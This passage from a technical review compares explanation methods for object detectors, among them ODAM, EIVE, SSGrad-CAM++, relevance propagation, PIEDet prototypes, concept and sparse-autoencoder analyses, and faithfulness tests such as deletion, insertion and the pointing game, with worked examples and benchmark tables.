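| Share of the heat on objects that falls on the wrong ones | 73% | 66% | 20% |
| People who identified the right person | 14% | 61% | 94% |

ODAM is clearly better at showing which object a map belongs to. The evidence that it is more faithful than D-RISE is weaker, since ODAM leads by 7 points on insertion but less than 1 on deletion. The figures for heat inside the box also overstate ODAM's advantage, because D-RISE's raw totals leave some heat on every pixel.

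### Separating neighbouring objects

ODAM's maps can still spill over onto neighbouring objects. Zhao and Chan tried to prevent this with Odam-Train, which trains a detector to produce similar maps for boxes on the same object and different maps for boxes on different objects. The share of heat inside the box rose from 73% to 80%, but the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7. They suggest a trade-off, because a map that separates objects cleanly must leave out their context. Odam-Train also produces a new detector, whose maps don't explain the original one.

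The trained maps can also improve detection. Ordinary non-maximum suppression may delete the box around a person who stands partly behind another, because the two boxes overlap. Zhao and Chan's version keeps both boxes if their heatmaps are different enough. With this filter and Odam-Train, FCOS found 75% of heavily overlapping people instead of 62%, and processing time rose from 0.11 to 0.18 seconds per image.

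Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025), in *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, leave the detector unchanged and subtract the other objects' maps:

D_i = H_i − max over n ≠ i of H_n

At each point, the method subtracts the highest value in any other object's map from the value in object i's map. In a photograph of two overlapping cows, this removed most of the heat that had spilled from one to the other. But subtraction also removes real evidence that two detections share. If a detector relies partly on a tap to detect the basins on either side of it, the tap could disappear from both difference maps. Difference maps are therefore better for telling objects apart than for listing everything a detection depends on.

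### SSGrad-CAM++

SSGrad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's average weight but multiplies it by a "space map", which is the size of the gradient in each cell divided by the largest one:

S_k(i, j) = |∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)| / max |∂Y/∂A_k|

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) S_k(i, j))

In the example, the space map is 1 for the left-hand person and 0 for the right-hand one, so their values are 1 and 0. Unlike ODAM, SSGrad-CAM ignores the sign of the gradient in each cell. If a feature with a positive average weight supports the sink at the basin but counts against it at a nearby bowl, SSGrad-CAM treats the feature as support in both places.

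*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (SSGrad-CAM++; Yamauchi, 2024) corrects a different weakness. Averaging gradients gives small features too little weight, as *Grad-CAM++* (2017) had shown for classifiers. With 100 cells, a feature with a gradient of 1 in ten cells gets a weight of 0.1, while one with the same gradient in a single cell gets 0.01. SSGrad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, using weights that compensate for a feature's size. For a teddy bear, the earlier averaging method highlighted little more than the area near the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also highlighted the eyes and ears.

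It isn't clear whether SSGrad-CAM++ or ODAM is more faithful. With Faster R-CNN, Yamauchi measured an insertion score of 0.94 for SSGrad-CAM++, 0.78 for D-RISE with 1,000 masks, and 0.75 for ODAM. With FCOS, Xia and colleagues measured insertion scores of 46 for ODAM and 27 for SSGrad-CAM++ on a scale of 0 to 100, although the two nearly tied on deletion. Each team measured higher insertion scores for its own line of work. They used different detectors and different tests, since Xia and colleagues restored only as many pixels as the object's box contains. Yamauchi also measured 0.85 for Grad-CAM++, which is higher than ODAM's score even though Grad-CAM++ doesn't separate objects of the same class. A map can therefore get a high insertion score even if it highlights the wrong objects as well as the right one.

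### Averaging over noisy copies

Gwon and Howell's tool, ODSmoothGrad, reduces the speckling in pixel-gradient maps. It runs the detector on 20 copies of the photograph, each with slightly different random noise, and averages the resulting maps. Because the detections shift a little from copy to copy, the tool treats two boxes as the same object if their IoU is at least 0.7. It produces five maps per detection, one for the class and one for each side of the box.

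In a limited validation, Gwon and Howell divided object outlines into thirds and checked whether, for example, the map for the left side of a box overlapped the left third more than the middle. They report a good match, along with some maps that highlighted unrelated features. The check mainly tests plausibility, because a detector could place the left side of a box using something further away, like the leg beside the surfboard.

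*DExT* (2022) is a toolkit that applies gradient methods to both boxes and labels. Here too, recent detectors such as EfficientDet seemed easier to explain when the researchers looked at the maps, but their measurements did not show that any one detector was more interpretable than the others.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score among the parts of the network that produced it. It starts with the full score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit shares its portion among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

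R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_m a_m w_mj] R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer, and R is the relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and receives 4 from one input and 2 from another, those inputs get relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. In this basic form, ignoring bias terms, the total relevance stays the same in every layer down to the pixels, which is not true of a gradient map.

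The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, so their shares are 60 and −59 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions change the rule to prevent this, and different changes can give different maps. The method also needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, so it is harder to transfer to a new detector than a gradient method is.

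Researchers have adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to the one-stage detectors SSD and YOLOv5. Gwon and Howell note that these versions explain the class but not the position of the box. Another variant traces relevance through one learned concept at a time.

### How EIVE uses attention

DETR's object queries collect information from the image through cross-attention, which works in three steps. The network compares a query's vector with a "key" vector for every location, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the locations' "value" vectors:

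attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = attention × V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of the vectors. If the sink's query has comparison scores of 2 for the tap, 1 for the basin and 0 for the window, the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights already form a heatmap for one object when arranged by location.

EIVE, by Xiang and colleagues, turns these weights into an explanation. It first finds the query that best matches the target, scoring each query by its probability for the target class times its IoU with the target box. DETR's decoder updates each query in six successive layers, so EIVE collects the chosen query's attention maps from all six. Maps from layers where the query matched the target better count for more.

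EIVE then takes both an ordinary average and a geometric average of the six maps. The geometric average is low if any layer's value is close to zero. The final map is the square root of the product of the two averages, so it favours places that receive attention in every layer. For example, with two equally weighted layers, a location with values of 0.4 and 0.4 gets a final value of 0.4, while a location with 0.79 and 0.01 gets only 0.19, although its ordinary average is the same.

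EIVE needs no gradients or masks, and it works with later detectors in which each query samples only a few points. Xiang and colleagues tested it on five DETR-like detectors, explaining only correct detections. The table shows their COCO results for two of these detectors. Insertion and deletion refer to the class score, and the times are for one object on an RTX 3090 graphics card, excluding the original detection.

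| Detector | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Heat inside the box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 26% | 0.17 |
| DETR | D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 9% | 18 |
| DETR | Visual Precision Search | 0.238 | 0.796 | 17% | 63 |
| DETR | EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 77% | 0.04 |
| Deformable DETR | ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 30% | 0.23 |
| Deformable DETR | D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.320 | 10% | 42 |
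| Deformable DETR | Visual Precision Search | 0.310 | 0.314 | 21% | 111 |
| Deformable DETR | EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 92% | 0.08 |

EIVE had the best insertion score for the class on three of the five detectors, and Visual Precision Search had the best on the other two. When Xiang and colleagues measured the fit of the box instead, EIVE had the best insertion score on all five. EIVE had the best deletion score for the class only on DETR, but the differences on the other detectors were small. The black-box methods ran with reduced settings (2,000 masks for D-RISE and 50 patches for Visual Precision Search). Their usual settings might have given better scores but would have taken longer.

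### Does attention show what drove the output?

An attention weight shows how much of a location's value vector went into the query, not how much the location affected the detection. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a region counted against a label. The same weights feed both the label and the box, so they can't separate the reasons for each.

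DETR's encoder also mixes information between locations before the queries attend to the image, so the vector at the basin may contain information about the tap. A query that attends only to the basin could therefore still depend on the tap, even though the heatmap would show no attention on the tap.

EIVE's insertion and deletion tests partly answer this objection. They change the actual pixels, so good scores show that the highlighted regions do help the detector. But on most of the detectors, removing the pixels EIVE highlighted was slightly less damaging than removing those chosen by masking. It should be at least as damaging if EIVE found everything important. Xiang and colleagues, discussing similar results on other datasets, suggest that masking methods highlight a wider area that includes context. If so, the detectors probably use some context that EIVE does not highlight.

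The high share of heat inside the box doesn't help settle the question, since a plain rectangle filling the box would score 100%. EIVE's inputs are intrinsic to the detector, but the way it combines the layers adds choices that are not part of the detector. On Deformable DETR, replacing a simple average of the layers with EIVE's combination raised the share of heat inside the box from 75% to 92%, but Xiang and colleagues compared these versions only on where the heat fell, not on faithfulness.

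A more direct test would change the attention weights, for example by blocking the query's access to the tap, and see whether the sink disappears. Randomising the network's weights would show whether the maps depend on what it has learned. Zhao and Chan ran such a test on ODAM, but Xiang and colleagues did not run one on EIVE.

They did show that training can change where attention goes. When they penalised Deformable DETR for attending to distant background, its mAP rose from 0.382 to 0.396 in one setting and its insertion score from 0.327 to 0.357. The share of heat inside the box rose from 79% to 94%, as expected from the penalty. The better insertion score suggests that the maps improved in more than appearance. But the penalty applies only to the queries' attention, so context could still reach the queries through the encoder.

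### Speed and access compared with black-box methods

The main benefit of access to a detector's internals is speed, though published times vary. Zhao and Chan report 2 milliseconds for an ODAM map, while Xiang and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds on the same type of graphics card. The difference may come from the choice of layer. Zhao and Chan mostly used features near the end of the detector. Xiang and colleagues used the last stage of the backbone (the part that first extracts features), so their gradients had to pass back through the whole transformer. Even at 0.2 seconds, ODAM is about a hundred times faster than D-RISE.

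The speed advantage shrinks in crowded images, because D-RISE can reuse the same masks for every object. On Cityscapes street scenes, D-RISE took 6.7 seconds per object with DETR, compared with 0.45 for ODAM and 0.34 for EIVE. Visual Precision Search took 132 seconds.

Gradient methods need the model's weights and software that can backpropagate through the network. EIVE needs the attention weights and a detector built around object queries, which rules out YOLO and Faster R-CNN. None of these methods can explain the detections of a commercial service that returns only boxes.

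Access to a detector's internals also lets researchers examine candidates that the final filtering removed, so they can apply gradient methods to objects the detector didn't report. Chen and colleagues tried ODAM on objects that Grounding DINO had missed. Restoring patches in the order ODAM ranked them recovered 14% of the objects, about half as many as D-RISE's rankings did.

### The choice of layer

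Users of gradient methods have to choose a layer, just as D-RISE users have to choose a patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was worse at separating classes in earlier layers of a network. Zhao and Chan found that later layers gave smoother and more concentrated maps.

A layer can also be too late in the network. In the small YOLOv3, each score depends on the features of one cell, so ODAM would highlight only that cell if it used the layer just before the scores. The map would show which cell made the prediction, but not which parts of the photograph influenced that cell. A map can therefore be concentrated because of the chosen layer, so anyone who publishes one should name the layer.

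### Text-prompted detectors

Gradient methods did badly on Grounding DINO, which mixes the words of the prompt with the image features. On COCO photographs, Chen and colleagues measured insertion scores of 0.21 for SSGrad-CAM++, 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 0.31 for ODAM, all lower than those of D-RISE and the other black-box methods. They attribute the low scores to this mixing, which makes the gradients reflect both the words and the picture.

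They did not test this explanation separately, but Xiang and colleagues' results give it some support. Grounding DINO was developed from DINO, a detector that takes no text input. On DINO, ODAM had a higher insertion score than D-RISE (0.28 versus 0.25). The two studies used different layers, images and numbers of masks, so the text input may not be the only reason for the reversal. A fairer test would run both methods on DINO and Grounding DINO with the same photographs and comparable layers.

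Florence-2 presents a different obstacle. Because it gives no confidence scores, Chen and colleagues left gradient methods out of their tests on it.

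## Detectors that show prototypes, concepts or written reasons

A heatmap that is bright on a dog's head could mean that the detector responded to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the collar. *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (Galdi and Giot) describes this as a common weakness of existing methods, which highlight regions without explaining what they mean. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adds that a detector's heatmap often resembles its bounding box, so it gives the user little information beyond the box itself.

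Some researchers have tried to supply the missing "what" by building detectors that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. Others look for recognisable concepts inside ordinary detectors, or have a model write out its reasons. This is still a small part of the field. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad sort explanation methods for detectors into four families, none of them for prototypes or concepts.

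### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should restrict a model to a form of reasoning that people in the field can follow, rather than explain a black box. The model's calculation is then itself the explanation. Adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box leaves engineers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not, as a general rule, less accurate than black boxes, though this is the usual objection to them. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results,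 which exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

She also argues from theory that a finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include an interpretable one. This is a reason to look for an interpretable detector, but it doesn't specify what one would look like. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She concedes that interpretable models take more effort to build, and that some field might need a black box, although she has not come across such a field.

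Rudin's example from vision is a network that classifies birds. During training, it picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts that most resemble its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. She reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the black-box networks they were derived from.

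Prototype networks are only partly interpretable. A user can see that the network matched one bird's head with another's, but not whether it used colour, shape or the stripe above the eye. *Birds look like cars* (2025) disputes the belief that built-in interpretability makes a model safer. It cites earlier work that broke a prototype network with altered images and poisoned training data, and adds attacks that manipulate the prototypes.

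Carmakers have a practical interest in interpretable detectors. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that existing safety standards don't suit uninterpretable networks, and propose an interpretable pedestrian detector as a basis for a safety argument. Their *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* reports that networks of this type, trained on synthetic images, generalise better to real images. If that result holds, requiring a detector to be interpretable could sometimes improve its accuracy.

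### How PIEDet works

*PIEDet* adds prototypes to a one-stage detector and uses YOLOv8 as its baseline. The network lays three grids over the image, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, for small, medium and large objects respectively. Each grid has one prototype per class and one for the background, so a model with 12 classes has 39 prototypes.

A prototype here is a vector with as many numbers as the feature vector in each cell. The score for class k in cell (i, j) is:

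S_k(i, j) = σ(z(i, j) · p_k + b_k)

In this formula, z is the cell's feature vector, p_k is the prototype scaled to length 1, b_k is a constant for the class, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose z is (3, 1), the dog prototype is (0.8, 0.6), the cat prototype is (0.6, −0.8), and both constants are −1. The sum for "dog" is 2.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 2, which σ converts to 0.88. The sum for "cat" is 1.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 0, which becomes 0.5.

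These scores determine both the label and the explanation. To make a map for "dog", the software enlarges the three grids of dog scores to the size of the image, averages them and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1.

Training uses the ordinary losses, which penalise wrong labels and boxes, plus two new ones. The regularisation loss pushes the prototypes towards right angles to each other, like the dog and cat vectors above, so that a feature matching one class doesn't automatically match another. The matching loss treats cells inside an annotated dog box as "dog" and cells outside every box as background, and penalises scores that disagree. This loss uses only objects up to 32 pixels wide and high for the finest grid, objects up to 128 pixels for the middle grid, and objects of any size for the coarsest.

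The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, in percent, on dark photographs (ExDark), hazy street scenes (RTTS) and photographs with artificial fog (VOC2012-FOG).

| Version | ExDark | RTTS | VOC2012-FOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 64.4 | 74.4 | 58.9 |
| With the matching loss only, without the size limits | 58.6 | 74.0 | 59.5 |
| With the regularisation loss only | 66.5 | 73.9 | 62.8 |
| PIEDet with a simpler, cosine-based regularisation | 62.9 | 75.4 | 54.7 |
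| Full PIEDet | 69.1 | 76.0 | 63.7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains over YOLOv8 of 4.7%, 1.6% and 4.8%, but these are percentage points. The gain on RTTS is the least certain because the test set has only 433 images, the paper gives a single result for each setting, and another table lists YOLOv8 at 74.6, which reduces the gain to 1.4 points. On ordinary photographs from VOC2012, PIEDet gained 4 points, and it ran slightly faster than YOLOv8.

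The finished detector therefore shows no loss of accuracy, which supports Rudin. But some intermediate versions did worse than plain YOLOv8, by almost 6 points in one case, so accuracy depends heavily on how developers build in the restriction. Someone who had tried only the cosine-based version might have concluded that prototypes reduce accuracy.

### How intrinsic is the explanation?

PIEDet's map consists of scores that the detector uses to choose labels, but an ordinary one-stage detector has such scores too. The small YOLOv3 in the previous section calculates its scores in the same form, so one could also call its class weights prototypes and draw its scores as a map. PIEDet differs in how it scales and trains the vectors.

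Both maps also come from a very late layer, so they show which cells made a prediction but not what influenced those cells. If a detector recognises a frisbee partly by the dog beside it, the frisbee map can still be bright only on the frisbee. The matching loss makes this harder to notice because it trains every cell inside a box to score highly, so heat inside the box is partly a result of that training.

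The faithfulness results are consistent with this concern. *PIEDet* compares its maps with post-hoc methods on four insertion and deletion measures for each of the three datasets. ODAM, the gradient method that explains one detection at a time, did better than PIEDet in nine of these twelve comparisons, including all four on ExDark and every deletion measure. PIEDet has a clearer advantage in speed and memory use. On ExDark, its explanations took about two-thirds as long as ODAM's and used about a ninth of the memory.

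PIEDet makes one map per class, so two dogs in a photograph share a map. The evaluation therefore scored each map against all the well-detected objects of its class together. Each map also averages the scores from three grids, which makes it even harder to connect to a single detection. A small dog that scores 0.9 on the finest grid and 0 on the other two gets 0.3 on the map, the same as a patch of background that scores 0.3 on all three.

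PIEDet predicts the bounding box in a separate branch without prototypes, so its prototypes don't explain the box. Its map could not have shown, for example, why the umbrella's box in the D-RISE experiments stretched along the handle.

A PIEDet prototype is a list of numbers, whereas Rudin's bird network ties each prototype to a piece of a real photograph. An engineer could try to work out what a PIEDet prototype means by collecting the image regions that match it best and looking for what they have in common, but the result would be the engineer's interpretation. A single vector also has to cover dogs seen from the front, from behind and curled up asleep. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, similarly criticise concept methods because a single vector doesn't capture how varied a concept's examples are. They compute one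 vector per image instead and look for clusters and outliers.

PIEDet doesn't really solve the problem with heatmaps, because its output is still a heatmap and the user can't tell whether the ears or the collar mattered.

### Concepts inside an ordinary detector

Concept methods leave the detector unchanged and look for meaningful units within it. In one approach, a researcher chooses a concept, such as a wheel, records the network's activations for images with and without wheels, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that separates them becomes the concept's vector.

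*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) combines such vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation to test detections by SSD and Faster R-CNN for concepts such as eyes, wheels, clouds and water. It uses only concepts that the simple classifier recognises with more than 85% accuracy. Relevance propagation is necessary because a network can represent wheels without using them for a particular detection. However, someone has to think of each concept first, and few people would list taps as a concept for sinks.

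Concept relevance propagation instead starts from the network's own units. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the original method. Dreyer and colleagues adapted it to detectors as L-CRP, treating each channel of a convolutional layer (one feature at all its positions) as a concept.

L-CRP first passes the class score of one detection back through the network and adds up the relevance that reaches each channel to rank the concepts. It then repeats the backward pass but lets relevance through only one channel, which produces a heatmap for that concept. To show what the channel stands for, it finds the images in which the channel was most relevant and crops them to the relevant parts. A person names the concept after looking at the crops.

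Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 channels for parts of dogs contributed to the detection of a frisbee. When they painted the dog out of the photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. When they switched off the dog channels in unaltered photographs, the raw score for "frisbee" fell by about 6% in images that contained a dog and did not change significantly in images without one.

The second experiment is better evidence that the concept itself matters, since painting out a dog changes many other things in the picture. It also suggests that the effect is usually modest and that the missed frisbee was a striking case. The same test showed that surfboard detections depend more on concepts for people than person detections depend on concepts for surfboards. This makes sense because 97% of the training images with a surfboard also contain a person, while only 5% of those with a person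 contain a surfboard.

A heatmap could also have highlighted the dog. L-CRP shows that the network uses the highlighted features for dogs in other images too, which a heatmap of one photograph can't show.

Names for concepts can mislead, though. One YOLOv6 channel responded to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats, so someone who had looked only at the boats might have called it "water". To cover 80% of the relevance in YOLOv6, a person would also need to study at least 18% of the channels in a typical layer, or about 90 concepts in a layer with 512 channels. Like other versions of relevance propagation for detectors, L-CRP does not explain the position of the box.

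### Features and circuits

Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders to separate mixtures like blankets, feathers and water. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a feature vector x as a much longer list of numbers, keeps only the k largest, and reconstructs the original from those:

code = TopK(E(x))

x ≈ D(code)

E encodes the vector and D decodes it. Only a few units can be active at once, so each tends to represent something more specific than a channel does.

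Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained a sparse autoencoder on features from the decoder of the text-prompted detector Grounding DINO. For each unit, they looked at the 64 objects in COCO's validation images that activated it most. Some units responded to animals, parts of objects or people playing on the ground. Another responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a phone, sometimes even when the object was unclear or absent. The researchers suggest that the detector may use hands as a shortcut for detecting these objects.

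This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. Hands are usually next to phones, so a box around a supposed phone will often contain a hand whether or not the detector relies on the hand. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a suitable standard for explanations of vision models, which should be testable through controlled experiments and allow precise intervention. The obvious experiment here is to set the hand unit to zero and see whether the phantom phones disappear. Nandigramwar and colleagues built a tool for making such changes, but their main results don't include this test.

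Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) did intervene in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, although on whole components instead of concepts. They set random portions of the weights in three transformer detectors to zero, with 100 random selections for each setting. In DETR, removing half of the encoder's self-attention weights lowered the box-quality measure by 39 percentage points and the classification score by 29. Doing the same to the decoder's cross-attention, which EIVE uses for its maps, lowered box quality by 26 points. DETR's detections therefore depend heavily on encoder computation that a cross-attention map doesn't show. Deformable DETR was only about half as sensitive to damage in the encoder.

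Results like these are easy to overinterpret. *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) warns that researchers could mistake a loss measured with a fixed assignment of queries to objects for a loss in the whole detector. If damage to one query stops it from detecting the sink, another query may detect it instead, and the user would see no difference.

A circuit describes how features combine to produce an output, which is more ambitious than listing the features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups features with similar functions into a graph, then changes or transplants activations to test whether the graph predicts what the model does. It studies general vision-language models, not detectors, and finds that circuits annotated by people are still the most accurate and interpretable. Tracing a detector's circuits would also require accounting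 for the box and for competition between candidates.

### Written reasons

A written explanation can describe how an object's parts relate and which parts are missing, neither of which a heatmap can show. For example, "This is a sink because there is a tap above a basin" names two parts and their arrangement. Another explanation might mention the lack of a handle that would have made a bowl a mug. Vision-language models can produce such explanations along with their bounding boxes.

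Whether a written reason gives the cause of the detection depends partly on how the system produces it. In some designs, a detector draws the box and a separate language model writes the reason. One reason to combine them is that models that write well haven't always been good at locating objects. In tests by Nandigramwar and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from late 2024, had an average precision of 19.9 on COCO, compared with 48.5 for Grounding DINO. But a separate writer that receives only the photograph and the box has no access to the detector's computation. It can give a plausible explanation of why a person might call the object a sink, but this doesn't make the explanation faithful to that computation.

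When one model writes both the box and the reason, a reason written after the box can't have caused it, although it may still describe the cause correctly. If the reason comes first, it becomes part of the input for the box and can influence it, but the model can also predict the box from the image alone.

A detector's written reason could be plausible but false. Suppose a model similar to the detector with the planted blue dots reported a hydrant because of a dot, but its written reason was that it had recognised the red body and the cap. That explanation would fit most photographs of hydrants, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

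Written reasons are specific enough to test. If the reason given for detecting a sink mentions the tap, an experimenter can paint out the tap and see whether the sink's score falls. If the reason comes before the box, the experimenter can replace "tap" with "window" in the text and see whether the detection changes. Someone with access to the model's internals can suppress its features for taps, as in circuit tracing, and check both the box and the sentence. If the sentence changes but the detection doesn't, the detection probably didn't depend on the tap, even though the written reason mentioned it.

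## How explanations are tested for faithfulness

Painting a tap out of an image tests only whether the detector relied on it to find that one sink. Researchers who propose an explanation method want to test thousands of heatmaps, and no dataset records which pixels a detector relied on, so they use indirect measures on which a faithful heatmap should score well. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list insertion, deletion and the share of heat inside the object's box as the three most common measures for detectors. All three can give an unfaithful map a good score or a faithful map a bad one.

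### The pointing game

The pointing game counts a hit if the hottest point of a heatmap falls on the human-annotated object. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of maps. Some researchers accept any point inside the object's box, while others require it to be inside the object's outline. A variant, the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of the heat that falls inside the box.

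Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such tests assume the detector uses only the object and not its context. If a detector recognises a sink mainly from the tap above it, a faithful map is hottest on the tap and counts as a miss, while a map that wrongly highlights the basin counts as a hit. Drawing a bright dot in the middle of every correct box could get a nearly perfect score without any examination of the network. The pointing game is useful for catching maps that highlight the wrong object, but it measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

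Zhao and Chan count a similar measure among their faithfulness tests, the IoU between the part of the heatmap above some threshold and the object's annotated outline. People drew the outline, so a high score shows that the map agrees with people, but the detector may have used something else.

The two versions of the pointing game can also rank the same maps differently. In photographs of battery parts, Andres and colleagues found that D-RISE's hottest point was on the right object 97% of the time, compared with 77% for LIME. But only 4% of D-RISE's heat was inside the boxes, compared with 16% of LIME's, probably because D-RISE leaves a little heat across the whole image.

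Missing maps can also inflate a method's score when they are left out of the average. The sliding window that produced no heatmaps for people beside a robot arm scored 100% on the pointing game and up to 98% on the energy version. Andres and colleagues note under the results that they excluded the failures from the average.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of heat, hottest first, and runs the detector after each step. If the map is faithful, the score for the target should fall quickly. The result is the area under the curve of the score against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. Suppose that two maps of the same sink give these scores:

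| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each interval is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the scores at its two ends. The area is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0) ≈ 0.21 for map A and 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 0.51 for map B. Map A is better because removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers the detector's score more than removing those map B ranks highest.

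Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels the map marks as most important first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. If the scores for map A are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.66.

Insertion and deletion don't penalise a map for highlighting the tap if the detector uses it, which is a big advantage over the pointing game. The two tests also catch different mistakes. Suppose a detector can find a bicycle from either wheel alone, and a heatmap highlights the front wheel but not the rear one. The map scores well on insertion, because the front wheel is enough, but poorly on deletion, because the detector still finds the bicycle from the rear wheel. If the detector needs both wheels, the same map scores well on deletion and poorly on insertion.

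Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels. A map that rates the tap at 0.90 and the basin at 0.89 gets the same score as one that rates them at 0.90 and 0.10, although a reader would draw different conclusions from the two maps.

The result also depends on which output the researchers track. Chen and colleagues tested methods on the text-prompted detector Grounding DINO. D-RISE had a slightly better deletion score than D-HSIC when they tracked confidence and overlap together (0.040 versus 0.044, where lower is better), but D-HSIC was better when they tracked overlap alone (0.33 versus 0.36).

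The choice of detector affects the deletion score even more. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the gradient method ODAM scored 0.77 on DETR, 0.29 on Conditional DETR and 0.17 on DAB-DETR, three detectors from the same family. A deletion score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other methods on the same detector and images.

### Several objects of the same class

Deletion was designed for classifiers, and applying it directly to detectors fails when an image contains several similar objects. Suppose a heatmap correctly highlights one of two people. Erasing that person leaves the other, so the highest score for "person" in the image hardly changes, and the map is rated poorly.

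Andres and colleagues correct this with D-Deletion. At each step, it records the highest value of:

O_j × [C_j = C_t] × [IoU(d_t, d_j) > γ]

Here O_j is the score of detection j, C_j is its label, and t marks the target. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so only detections with the right label and in roughly the right place count. The threshold γ sets the required overlap. As before, the result is the area under the curve.

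The difference was large for individual batteries, many of which could appear in one photograph:

| Method | Deletion | D-Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| D-RISE | 0.62 | 0.03 |

LIME, RISE and D-RISE all look poor on ordinary deletion, but D-RISE does well on D-Deletion, where erasing the pixels its maps ranked highest made the detector lose the chosen battery. LIME and RISE were built for classifiers and made one map for all the batteries, so the test often erased the wrong ones first. The dataset has only seven images of one type of scene, but the same problem should arise in any crowded picture.

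The threshold makes D-Deletion abrupt. If γ is 0.5, a box whose IoU falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as gone. Petsiuk and colleagues had already included location more smoothly by tracking D-RISE's similarity score, which has IoU as one of its factors.

### D-RISE's benchmark table

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with plain gradients and Grad-CAM on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images:

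| Measure | Gradients | Grad-CAM | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (box) | 0.7304 | 0.5232 | 0.9656 |
| Pointing game (outline) | 0.5195 | 0.4209 | 0.8458 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0464 | 0.0762 | 0.0440 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.4561 | 0.4050 | 0.5622 |

D-RISE scores best on every measure, but its margin varies widely. It leads plain gradients by 24 percentage points on the pointing game with boxes, but only barely on deletion.

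The curve helps explain the near-tie. A detection would get an area of 0.044 if its score stayed at 0.88 while the first 5% of the pixels were removed, then dropped to zero. With either method, the detection must be nearly gone soon after the test begins. The rest of the curve is almost flat, so the test hardly compares how the two methods rank the other pixels. The table also gives no result for pixels removed in random order, so a reader can't tell how much of the low area comes from the heatmaps and how much from the detector's fragility.

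The deletion test probably destroys the detection in different ways for the two methods. D-RISE highlights patches, so the test blacks out something like a face. Gradient maps are speckled, so the test scatters black dots over the image, and slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly alter a network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the insertion scores fit it. D-RISE leads on insertion by 0.56 to 0.46, as would be expected if blacking out scattered dots can ruin a picture of a cat but restoring them doesn't produce a recognisable one.

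The pointing game checks whether a map's most salient pixel is on the right object. Plain gradients do badly on this test partly because, as Petsiuk and colleagues found, their maps can't be used to explain one particular detection in YOLOv3. The deletion test barely penalises a map that highlights a few pixels on a neighbouring person as well as the target, because erasing them all still removes the target.

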